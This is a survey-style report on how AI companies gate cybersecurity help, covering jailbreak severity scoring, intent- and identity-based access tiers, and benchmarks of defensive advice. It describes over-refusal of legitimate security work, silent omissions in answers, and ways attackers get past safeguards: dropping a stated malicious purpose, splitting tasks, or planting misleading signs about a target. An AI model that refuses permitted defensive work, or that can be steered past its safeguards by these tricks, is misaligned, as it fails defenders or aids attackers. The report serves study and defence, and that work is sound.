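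This makes sense if the scale is meant to measure the immediate harm from known outputs. It is less suitable for judging what else a technique might reveal, which was the unresolved question in June. The choice of comparison also matters a great deal, because the other three scores count as soon as capability gain rises above zero. Officials who tested harder vulnerabilities could reach a much higher level than Anthropic for the same jailbreak.

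The moving baseline also means that when any company releases a stronger model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models rate as less severe on this scale. The lower ratings accurately reflect what an attacker gains from each jailbreak, but they could make the overall risk look smaller just as dangerous abilities become easier to obtain.

Resilient Cyber welcomes the scale as a starting point but warns that it may repeat the mistakes of CVSS, the system that rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Many organisations used CVSS scores alone to decide what to fix first, although a basic score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected computer. Anthropic's four criteria similarly don't account for where a jailbreak is used, although the same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer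 service chatbot.

The article also questions whether AI companies should control a scale that rates failures in their own products. It suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in that choice, but Anthropic does have a conflict of interest, because a low score in June would have helped it get its model back. In late November 2026, the company still described the scale as an early draft.

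## Should the answer depend on who asks, why, or what is asked?

The Fable 5 dispute was partly about what a safeguard should be based on. Officials objected to what the model had produced, while Moussouris defended the exchange because the user had asked for a repair. Neither argument depended on who the user was. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both given a user's identity more weight in deciding what their models will do.

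### Stated purpose

A penetration tester differs from an intruder in purpose, so purpose seems the natural thing to judge. It is also easy to ask about, because the user can explain it in a sentence without anyone checking documents. Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about intent and authorisation instead of refusing whatever resembles a harmful request. They point out that permission in real security work is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role, and they argue that models should be able to take it into account.

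An attacker can type the same sentence as a defender. Linder and colleagues argue that a request alone can't reliably reveal a user's intent, because a malicious user may hide it. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that users don't state their intent plainly, but suggest that models infer it from more of the conversation and learn from past mistaken refusals. More context would help a defender who has spent an hour repairing a server, but a patient attacker could produce a similar conversation.

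A claim of good purpose is reassuring only if defenders are more likely than attackers to make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 980 defenders and 20 attackers make the same request. Half the defenders mention their job, and every attacker falsely claims to be a defender. Then 510 people claim to be defenders, and 20 of them (3.9%) are attackers, compared with 2% of everyone who asked, so the claim is a slight reason for suspicion. This might help explain why some models refuse more often when a user makes such a claim. If only a quarter of the attackers lied, the share would fall to 1% and the claim would be mildly reassuring, but more attackers would start lying once they learned that it worked.

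An admission of bad purpose is much better evidence, because few people falsely say they are planning a crime. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from security professionals it has verified. But this rule stops only attackers who reveal their intent. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of the exploit tasks that had no stated purpose.

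Models can also invent a good purpose for the user. Jones and colleagues asked models why they had agreed to plan security tests of live websites, and in 69% of the explanations the models cited a defensive purpose that was not in the instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 apologised afterwards and asked to see proof of authorisation. The researchers consider this habit worrying because anyone can easily forge such proof.

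### Technical content

Linder and colleagues, whose framework comes from the security company Irregular, propose ignoring the stated purpose and rating what the answer would do. They published the framework in February 2026. It has five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none | Full or near-full automation |
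| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user were an attacker | Negligible | Critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct answer demonstrates | No security knowledge | Ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible | Essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders would make the request | Almost never | Routinely |

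The four code-scanning requests described earlier cover the whole range of the first dimension. The syntax check is rated as none, the vulnerability scan as minimal, the scan with exploits as meaningful, and the version that also attacks targets as near-full automation.

Each rating depends on how much work the attacker has left, not on the number of steps. Legitimate users often make a closely related request, which is to scan a company's code and propose repairs. A developer who allowed only the first two requests in the series would therefore preserve this everyday check but turn away testers who need a working exploit.

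The other dimensions help estimate how much attackers and defenders gain from an answer. An answer that supplies most of an easy attack may add little to what the attacker could have done alone, so Linder and colleagues consider contribution and complexity together. They judge the risk from each answer separately, but add up the benefit across all the defenders who would make the request. Complexity affects both risk and benefit, because an expert answer helps inexperienced defenders as well as inexperienced attackers.

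To develop the framework, security experts rated requests and then looked for pairs with identical ratings that seemed to deserve different treatment. They used each pair to refine the definitions or add a dimension, until they found no more obvious counterexamples.

The resulting ratings can separate requests that older schemes treat alike. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a specialised network device. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue lists both under the same technique. They rate the Windows request as less risky and less complex, and they expect legitimate users to make it more often, so a policy could allow the Windows request and refuse the other.

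### Identical actions, different introductions

The framework's strongest argument against relying on stated purpose comes from the pair of requests mentioned earlier. Each request was to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them and delete the activity logs. Three leading models all refused when the request had an openly malicious introduction and complied when it didn't.

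The experts judged that the actions would contribute meaningfully to an attack, with medium risk and little defensive benefit, and that legitimate users would rarely ask for them. Based on those ratings, the models were right to refuse the malicious version of the request and probably wrong to comply with the other version. An attacker could have got help by not mentioning the plan.

A developer still has to decide which combinations of ratings to allow. Linder and colleagues' strictest example policy permits only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would block a request to review the settings that direct a company's web and email traffic, because the experts rated the risk as medium. Yet the request contributes nothing to an attack and has significant defensive benefit, and the researchers acknowledge that this policy is too restrictive. Their two looser policies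 use all five dimensions, and both would allow the review. Only the most permissive policy would allow a request to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about certain traffic.

The ratings are also hard to produce at scale. Linder and colleagues used human experts, but a working service would need an automated classifier trained on their judgements. The experts sometimes disagreed, for example about how much experience one data-extraction task required. They found the frequency of legitimate use especially subjective, because their estimates depended on where they had worked. The researchers suggest estimating it from real usage data instead.

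A more serious weakness of rating each request separately, which the paper acknowledges, is that an attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each contribute very little. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example of such parts combining into a serious attack. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* therefore calls safeguards on individual requests necessary but not sufficient. Models can detect some splitting within a conversation, as Yang and colleagues' stepwise test showed, but not when an attacker spreads the parts over several accounts.

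Even perfect ratings wouldn't distinguish a penetration tester from an intruder who wanted the same exploit. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users a more permissive policy, which would make the answer depend again on who asks.

### What is the target?

When an agent can act on other computers, the same technique may be harmless on a practice site and dangerous on a hospital's site. In a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Jones and colleagues propose that an agent examine the target before deciding whether to attack it. The agent would inspect the site's responses, security certificate and content to work out what kind of system it is, and consider this evidence together with the user's stated purpose.

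One framework sorts targets into red, green and yellow. Agents should always refuse to attack red targets, which are high-impact systems in government, healthcare, power and transport. They should always agree to attack green targets, which are obviously artificial, such as the servers in hacking contests. Everything else is yellow, including most current security work, and the right response depends on context.

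Results from practice sites and realistic websites showed that models often judged a target by superficial signs. In a harder test, the agents had to plan a security assessment of features on live websites in the red fields, without attacking them. Six of the eight models never refused, the main finding in the conference abstract by Jones and colleagues. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Nemotron Super 120B, refused 13% and 4% of the time, respectively.

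The models often correctly identified these sites as real production sites. When the researchers asked after the first look at the site, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 95% of the time, and the other models did so between 44% and 98% of the time. Inspecting the target therefore isn't enough if the model doesn't act on what it finds. However, providing a plan contributes less to an attack than carrying out the plan, so some reasonable policies would allow these requests.

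An attacker can also control part of what the agent sees. In another version of the test, misleading signs led every model to mistake live sites for test environments at least 85% of the time. The fixed red category, however, would make an agent refuse to test the hospital's appointment system even for the hospital's own security team, because the agent can't reliably confirm their authority.

### Identity

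Checking users' identities before a conversation avoids relying on the model to guess whether they are honest. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues more broadly for "differential access", or shaping access to AI's hacking abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It argues that withholding these abilities from everyone leaves defenders exposed, because adversaries may steal advanced models, develop their own or use open models that are only slightly less capable.

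The report recommends tighter limits on access as a model's abilities become more dangerous. Developers could promote low-risk tools, restrict medium-risk ones to suitable defenders, and give only a select few access to the most dangerous. In its most restrictive example, a government or company would keep a powerful system to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences. Those organisations would learn about their weaknesses without being able to use the system to attack anyone.

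Identity is useful partly because it is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt. A verified user also has more to lose, because the company can trace misuse to a person or business and withdraw access. Verification still doesn't prove that a particular request is honest.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic formerly had two trusted access programmes. Project Glasswing covered the Mythos models, and the original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the filters on Opus and Sonnet for vetted professionals. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic announced an expanded programme that includes all three model families. It said that its generally available models deliberately block most cybersecurity work, and that defenders need another way to reach the same abilities.

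The new programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

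The hospital's analyst could apply for Defense Access as an individual, with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. If the hospital applied instead, it would give its legal name, address and registration number. Either applicant would have to describe their security work and have a paid plan or account. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access requires much more evidence. An in-house team must show that its organisation has an established security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs professional certifications, public work or a redacted test report. A security firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers, among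 other requirements.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. According to the October page, Anthropic moves existing Glasswing members to this tier without new approval for current models. Operators of critical infrastructure don't automatically qualify, and Anthropic expects most of them to need only Defense Access.

No tier permits mass destruction of data, attacks that overwhelm a service, physical damage, extortion or election interference. Approved users may still encounter mistaken blocks. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research that follows each bounty's rules. A firm that wants to use its access for clients must apply again for each service it offers. The programme changes only the cybersecurity filters, so approved users get no extra help with other subjects, such as biology.

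### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI began verifying defenders in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm had also obstructed good-faith work. In April, the company expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave some of them GPT-5.4-Cyber. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this model as a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse legitimate security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. The model's first users were vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also gave it to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute for testing.

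Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the expansion as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities. In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By late November, OpenAI offered the following:

| Access | Fewer refusals on | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
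| Standard | No models | Secure programming, code review, general defence | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities and patches | Individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | Newer general models as well, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | Organisations |

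GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval even within Daybreak Red. Individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and, according to OpenAI, protect their account with a physical security key. Approval doesn't relax the safeguards automatically. On newer models, the user or an administrator must also turn Daybreak on for the request.

OpenAI limits approved users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and bars them from passing their access on to customers. Its policy forbids dual-use activity that is malicious or unauthorised, or that goes beyond the permission given. In May, the company said its safeguards would still block approved users from stealing passwords, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

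The August launch also showed how much of a model's caution remains after the filters are gone. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
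| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the external filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still failed to complete 98% of these requests, evidently because of its own safety tuning. OpenAI had to train a model differently to get one that would do this work. The test measures willingness to respond, not the quality of the answers. In another OpenAI test, on finding vulnerabilities and writing reports, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, probably because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

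In April, OpenAI was admitting thousands of individuals, while Anthropic was giving Mythos only to selected organisations. Anthropic now lets approved individuals use Mythos 5.2, its most capable security model, with Defense Access. Individuals who apply to OpenAI can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Who is left out?

Any test of identity favours people whose work is documented. An independent researcher can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. A newly founded testing firm may have to wait a year before it meets Anthropic's requirements. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that managing access is administratively complex and may exclude small businesses. It also notes that many poorly resourced defenders, including schools and hospitals, already face frequent ransomware attacks.

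An organisation's location can also count against it. Anthropic considers the local legal environment and the risk that somebody might divert its technology or that a government might compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable concerns about a powerful hacking tool, but a foreign hospital can't do much about its country's laws. The US government's role in reviewing Specialized Access may also worry organisations in other countries that defend equally important systems.

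The companies offer some help to defenders who don't have access themselves. An approved security firm can use Claude on a client's behalf, as long as the client receives only finished work and never controls the model. OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program similarly lets approved partners build its cyber models into security products and services. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering free security scans to open-source projects and launched a programme that brings its models and engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure.

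These schemes could help a small hospital more than direct access would, because someone else supplies the expertise. They are less useful to an independent researcher, who needs to explore a problem interactively.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

Verifying a user's identity shows who opened an account, but not who is using it now or what they will do next. An account with fewer restrictions is also more valuable to a thief. If 5,000 people had such accounts and each had a 0.2% chance per year of losing control of theirs (both figures are invented), attackers would gain about ten accounts a year.

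Both companies have therefore made account security a condition of access. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require even Defense Access users to log in with a method that resists phishing, and will stop allowing API keys, the codes that let a program use an account. Red Team Access already requires background checks and devices controlled by the organisation. These measures make accounts harder to steal, but organisations vouch for their own compliance with many of them, and an employee who was once honest can still misuse their access.

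Monitoring is meant to catch what verification misses. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which professionals accept closer surveillance in exchange for access to Claude without its filters. This overstates the access, since some blocks remain. The trade has a real drawback for defenders, who may have to let an outside company retain confidential details of their weaknesses. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control.

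### Companies as gatekeepers

OpenAI said in April that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised objective criteria and automated checks, but it still reviews applications to its current programme. One factor is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves plenty of room for judgement. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days.

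The blog post *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares verification to the "know your customer" rules for banks. US law made banks liable for what criminals did with their money, even if the banks deliberately ignored the signs. The comparison supports checking identities, but legislators write the bank rules and apply them to every bank, while Anthropic and OpenAI each write their own. One company may therefore accept a professional whom the other rejects.

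The companies may also have commercial conflicts of interest. OpenAI sells Daybreak, a suite of security products, and decides which other security companies can build on its cyber models. An independent appeals process would make those decisions easier to trust, even if OpenAI has treated its competitors fairly.

Relying on a company's approval is especially risky in an emergency. Security researchers at Cisco Talos warn that if a defender's model refuses a task during a crisis, the attacker gains an advantage. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for a hospital that discovers a break-in today, so defenders need to apply in advance.

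### How the three work together

In practice, neither company relies on only one of these tests. A simplified version of their approach is to allow a request if:

*danger of the content* ≤ *limit for this user*, and *the user has stated no harmful purpose*

Models help verified users with more requests, but not with all of them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a request for a proof of concept for a published vulnerability and a request to run it against a live website.

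| Access in May 2026 | Proof of concept | Test on a live website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard | Blocked, or replaced with safer help such as a version checker | No example given |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Supplied | Declined, with an offer of safer checks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No example given | Supplied, after a trial on a local test service |

The proof of concept is the same for every user, so the answers in the first column differ because of who is asking. The trusted user's two requests get different answers because their content differs.

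A user may encounter several of these layers in one day. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes a programming session in which a classifier flagged the work as cybersecurity and stopped Claude Opus 5.5. The weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, and van de Meer then applied for verification. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a suspicious document can trigger a block even when the user's message is harmless.

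Even with the combined approach, verifying that a user is a professional tester doesn't establish that a website's owner has hired them. In OpenAI's live website example, the request names a target but doesn't mention permission to test it. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had authorisation.

Inspecting the target, as Jones and colleagues propose, would help an agent identify a live hospital website, but not confirm that the tester has a contract with the hospital. The site's owner could publish a permission naming the tester's verified account, which the agent could check before starting. Even then, the SudoBench results suggest that the agent might not go ahead with the authorised work.

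## How good is the defensive advice models give?

A model that agrees to help a defender can still give bad advice. Current models answer most everyday questions about passwords and scams well. They are much less reliable at judging whether code is safe, and their plans for cleaning up after a break-in tend to be incomplete.

### Everyday advice

In *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023), Chen, Arunasalam and Celik collected 122 popular misconceptions from research on what people believe about security. One was that any website using HTTPS is trustworthy, although HTTPS only protects the connection and doesn't show whether the site's owner is honest. In March 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether each claim was true.

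On average, the two chatbots endorsed the misconception 21.3% of the time. The error rate rose to 32.6% when the researchers repeated or reworded the questions, probably because this gave the chatbots more chances to get each misconception wrong. With rewording, the chatbots took more than one position on 44.7% of the misconceptions. They also cited evidence poorly, and 67.7% of the web addresses ChatGPT gave as sources were invalid.

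Those chatbots are long obsolete. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 450 questions adapted from Reddit, on subjects from lost accounts to stalking. Security experts wrote a marking scheme for each question, with points for including important facts and avoiding known mistakes. An automated grader then scored 40,500 answers. On a sample the experts also scored, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

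The models scored 82% on average, and the best, GPT 5.0, scored 87%. But 14% of all answers scored below 65%, ranging from 7% of GPT 5.0's answers to 36% of Qwen 3's. In most model families, each new version scored within three points of the previous one, and some scored lower.

Some of the weak answers were dangerous because of what they omitted. One user wanted to copy a file into an encrypted vault and delete it securely. Models correctly recommended the vault but didn't mention that the original file would stay on the disk, and they averaged 53% on this question. When a question about removing spyware involved an abusive partner, most models gave technical instructions without warning that suddenly removing it could provoke violence. Omissions were more common than errors overall. GPT 5.0 missed 15% of the facts that the experts wanted and made 7% of the mistakes they listed.

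In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 270 requests for advice that people had sent to chatbots. They put each request to each model ten times, scored the answers from 1 to 10 against a checklist, and measured whether the ten answers agreed.

| Model | Average score | Requests averaging 7 or more | Requests answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
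| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

Llama 4 gave the worst advice and was the most consistent model, so asking it again would usually produce the same poor advice. The commercial models' lead may be partly due to web search, which they had by default. Commercial models also drafted the checklists, although the researchers reviewed every one.

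Even a very high score didn't guarantee a correct answer. Two of Claude Opus 4.7's answers about HTTPS each scored at least 9. One correctly stated that HTTPS encrypts the connection and confirms the site's domain name, while the other wrongly claimed that it only encrypts. A user who received the second answer would have no reason to doubt it.

### Telling a flaw from safe code

A model that reviews the code of the hospital's appointment system can miss a real flaw or raise a false alarm. In September 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released the Deception Benchmark to measure both errors. According to AWS's *The state of AI for security*, the benchmark's safe samples contain a pattern that often signals a vulnerability, along with a protection that makes it harmless. For example, a program might use a visitor's text in a database query, which looks vulnerable to SQL injection, but handle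 the text so that the database never treats it as a command. In other safe samples, the protection is outside the code, such as a network rule that blocks the attack.

AWS tested how well 12 models could tell vulnerable samples from safe ones. About half of the 9,695 samples were vulnerable, and the models had to classify each one in a single step. AWS first asked directly whether a sample was vulnerable, then used a prompt that called for proof of an exploit. Each pair in the table shows the percentage of safe samples that the model called vulnerable, then the percentage of vulnerable samples that it called safe.

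| Model | Asked directly | Asked for proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 / 0.9 | 58.6 / 23.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0 / 1.5 | 10.1 / 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7 / 0.2 | 32.5 / 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5 / 5.2 | 24.9 / 16.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 / 1.1 | 10.2 / 44.2 |

When AWS asked directly about vulnerabilities, most models called almost everything vulnerable, so they missed very few real flaws. Asking for proof greatly reduced the false alarms, but the models then missed many more real flaws. No model kept both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for use in production.

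Suppose the hospital analyst has 1,000 suspicious pieces of code like these, and 100 contain a real flaw. Claude Opus 5 would find 95 of the flaws if asked directly, but also raise about 374 false alarms. If asked for proof, it would find 83 and raise about 224 false alarms. Most of its warnings would be wrong either way, and the analyst would have to check them all.

A model would raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code than in AWS's test, which left out samples that leading models classified easily. AWS also didn't test security products that let a model investigate in several steps. It doubts that extra steps would solve the problem, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real but no similar test proves that code is safe. More encouragingly, when asked directly, Opus 5 raised fewer than half as many false alarms as Opus 4.8.

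Results are better with proof, but producing that proof can conflict with the safeguards. To find out whether a flaw is real, a reviewer has to work out how an attacker would use it, and this is the kind of reasoning that cybersecurity filters are most likely to block.

### Writing secure code

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested whether agents write secure code when the user doesn't mention security. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the surrounding code, and asked six agents to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. They did this at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on the original flaw still succeeded.

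Five of the six agents wrote working code for about 90% of the tasks. But Claude Fable 5, the best of them, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1% of the tasks, and the others did so for 16.4% to 24.7%. Fable 5 might have done slightly better without Anthropic's filters, which stopped some of its attempts. A user who tried most of these programs would see them work and have no sign of the security flaws.

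These tasks were harder than average because the researchers favoured vulnerabilities with complicated repairs in large programs. Flaws are less common in everyday code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 files from the code-sharing site GitHub, all written with the help of AI tools. Python files had the highest rate of weaknesses, with at least one detected in 12.1% of them.

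The agents avoided some kinds of flaw far more often than others. Their code worked and was secure in 34.3% of tasks that involved memory errors, but in only 0.7% of tasks where the program could reveal private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers routinely prevent memory errors, whereas deciding which data to withhold requires thinking about how people will use and attack the finished program.

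Adding a one-sentence request for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained more than 15 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one. Most models can therefore write more secure code than they do by default. The request hardly helped with private information, though, so a user who cares about a particular risk should probably name it.

### Investigating a break-in

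*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on the job the hospital analyst would face after a successful attack. Each model received a hacked server's security alerts and a copy of its disk, and had to explain what had happened and write a repair plan. The researchers used ten servers and designed the attacks so that 60–70% of the attacker's actions triggered no alert. A model could find those actions only by searching the disk.

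Three judge models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts, with separate scores for finding problems and for planning repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. Every model was worse at planning, and none fully dealt with any server. A typical plan included stopping the malicious program and deleting its files, but not replacing the passwords the attacker had stolen.

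Opus 4.7's top score for finding problems is a little misleading because it is an average of only nine of the ten scenarios, leaving out one that the model refused on every attempt. Counting that scenario as zero would lower the score to 71.1% and move the model from first place to eighth.

The models were still far better than a conventional scanner. They found 75.4% of what the checkpoints covered on malicious files, programs and network addresses, while the scanner found 43.6%. For persistence mechanisms, the figures were 58.8% and 2.1%. A model's report would therefore be a valuable start to an investigation, as long as the analyst didn't treat it as complete. *SIR-Bench* (2026), another test of incident investigation, gives a model no credit for repeating an alert. The default in its scoring is that no attack took place, unless the model finds further evidence.

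Malware analysts also usually have to work from the finished program, without its source code. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, wrote 19 programs from scratch, including four pieces of imitation malware, so that no model could have seen them in training. They produced 262 versions of these programs, many with protections that make them harder to analyse. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the versions it was graded on, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%.

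With its cybersecurity safeguards off and no limit on spending, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. This doesn't show how much the safeguards lowered the other two models' scores, because Astra is newer and had a larger budget. An analyst with four conflicting accounts of real malware would also have no answer key to check which was right.

Analysts also do threat intelligence, which means studying reports about attackers and their methods. According to *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), models can save analysts a lot of this work, but they struggle to select the important reports without including too many irrelevant ones, and to match an attacker's behaviour to the techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

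### Does safety tuning make the advice worse?

Safety tuning could weaken a model's advice without causing refusals, for instance by making the model vague about security. To test this, Li and colleagues compared two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, with publicly available versions of the same models that lack refusal behaviour. Comparing models from different companies wouldn't settle the question, because they differ in many other ways. The table shows each version's scores out of 100 on three diagnostic tasks.

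| Task | Gemma, standard | Gemma, no refusals | Qwen, standard | Qwen, no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether code is vulnerable | 58.4 | 57.2 | 55.7 | 56.8 |
| Name the type of flaw | 19.3 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 15.8 |
| Find the vulnerable lines | 4.4 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Refusals can't explain these differences, because both versions of Gemma nearly always gave a usable answer, and the standard Qwen gave more usable answers than the version without refusals. Any loss must therefore be in the quality of the answers, and it is small. The standard Gemma was slightly better at two of the three tasks. Both standard models were worse than the versions without refusals at finding the vulnerable lines, but all of them were right so rarely that a defender could hardly rely on any of them.

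Safety tuning doesn't explain most of the inconsistency. When Li and colleagues replaced neutral wording with security terms, the standard Gemma named a different type of flaw in 28% to 33% of cases, and the version without refusals did so in about 29%.

The researchers then asked both versions of Gemma to repair real vulnerabilities in three programming languages. When the requests were worded neutrally, the standard version did at least as well as the other.

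| Language | Vulnerabilities | Repaired, standard | Repaired, no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 59 | 2 | 1 |
| Python | 71 | 6 | 5 |
| C and C++ | 65 | 7 | 4 |

Mentioning permission or using professional security terms sharply reduced the number of usable Java patches from the standard version but hardly affected the version without refusals. In 118 such attempts, the version without refusals produced 80 usable patches and five complete repairs, while the standard version produced 21 usable patches and no complete repairs. Only 5 of the standard version's 21 patches produced a program that could be built, compared with 39 of the other version's 80.

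The version without refusals produced usable patches for 68% of requests, whether or not the wording was neutral. This is good evidence that the wording affected the standard version's refusal behaviour. Some of the standard version's missing patches were probably outright refusals, but the patches it did produce were also of lower quality, which suggests that refusals weren't the only problem.

The experiment tested one model on one programming language, without a provider's filters, and removing the refusal behaviour may have changed other abilities too. Within those limits, safety tuning did little harm to diagnosis or to repairs requested in neutral terms, but it greatly harmed Java repairs requested in the terms security professionals use.

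Extra training on security material isn't an easy way to fix this. *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) found that such training made four small open-weight models less safe. Adding explicit safety precautions to the training examples largely avoided the problem while keeping the models useful.

### When a partial answer is worse than a refusal

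Bounded assistance can look like a complete answer. Suppose a model gives the hospital analyst a cleanup plan but leaves out how to find the attacker's hidden accounts, because the same details would help someone create such accounts. If the analyst doesn't notice the gap, they may put the server back into use while the attacker still has access. After a refusal, the analyst would know that the job wasn't done and could ask a colleague or try another model.

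Whether a partial answer is worse than a refusal depends on how often users overlook the gap. Let *p* be the chance of overlooking it, *c* the cost of doing so, and *b* the benefit of the partial answer to a user who does notice. The partial answer is worse on average if:

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

If a partial answer saves two hours of work and an overlooked gap creates 100 hours of work (both figures are invented), a refusal is better when users overlook more than about 2% of gaps. An omission in advice on choosing a password manager might do very little harm, so a partial answer would nearly always be better.

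This calculation assumes that people who get a refusal find complete help elsewhere, but many won't. A small business with no security staff might do nothing after a refusal, so even a plan that removes only the visible malware could leave it better off. Incomplete advice is most dangerous for users who could get help elsewhere but stop looking because they think they already have the answer.

None of these studies measured how often people overlook a deliberate omission, but other research suggests that it happens. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research by Ji and colleagues in which developers trusted AI-written code too much, skipped careful review and rated it as more secure than code written by people. The incomplete cleanup plans and the advice about the encrypted vault probably resulted more from limited ability than from safety tuning, but an omission has the same consequences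 for the user whatever its cause.

An automated agent may be even less likely to notice a partial patch. When Anthropic's filters block a request, the program that sent it receives a notice and can stop or call a person. A partial patch arrives as an ordinary answer, so the program may install it and mark the flaw as repaired. The agent's own tests may not reveal the problem. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature for importing files, wrote 33 checks and fixed an error they revealed. Its code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked but failed all four security tests.

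Models could prevent much of this harm by stating plainly what they have left out. A defender would then know what still needed doing, and an attacker would learn little, having already asked for the missing part. Developers of agents could also have their software stop whenever an answer includes such a statement. But training has to encourage models to disclose gaps, and OpenAI's formula, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, rewards this only if the grader counts the disclosure as helpful.

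For code, a security test would also reveal a gap the model hadn't mentioned. But such a test is so similar to a proof of concept that the filters on many commercial models would probably block it.

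## Whom do refusals hinder, attackers or defenders?

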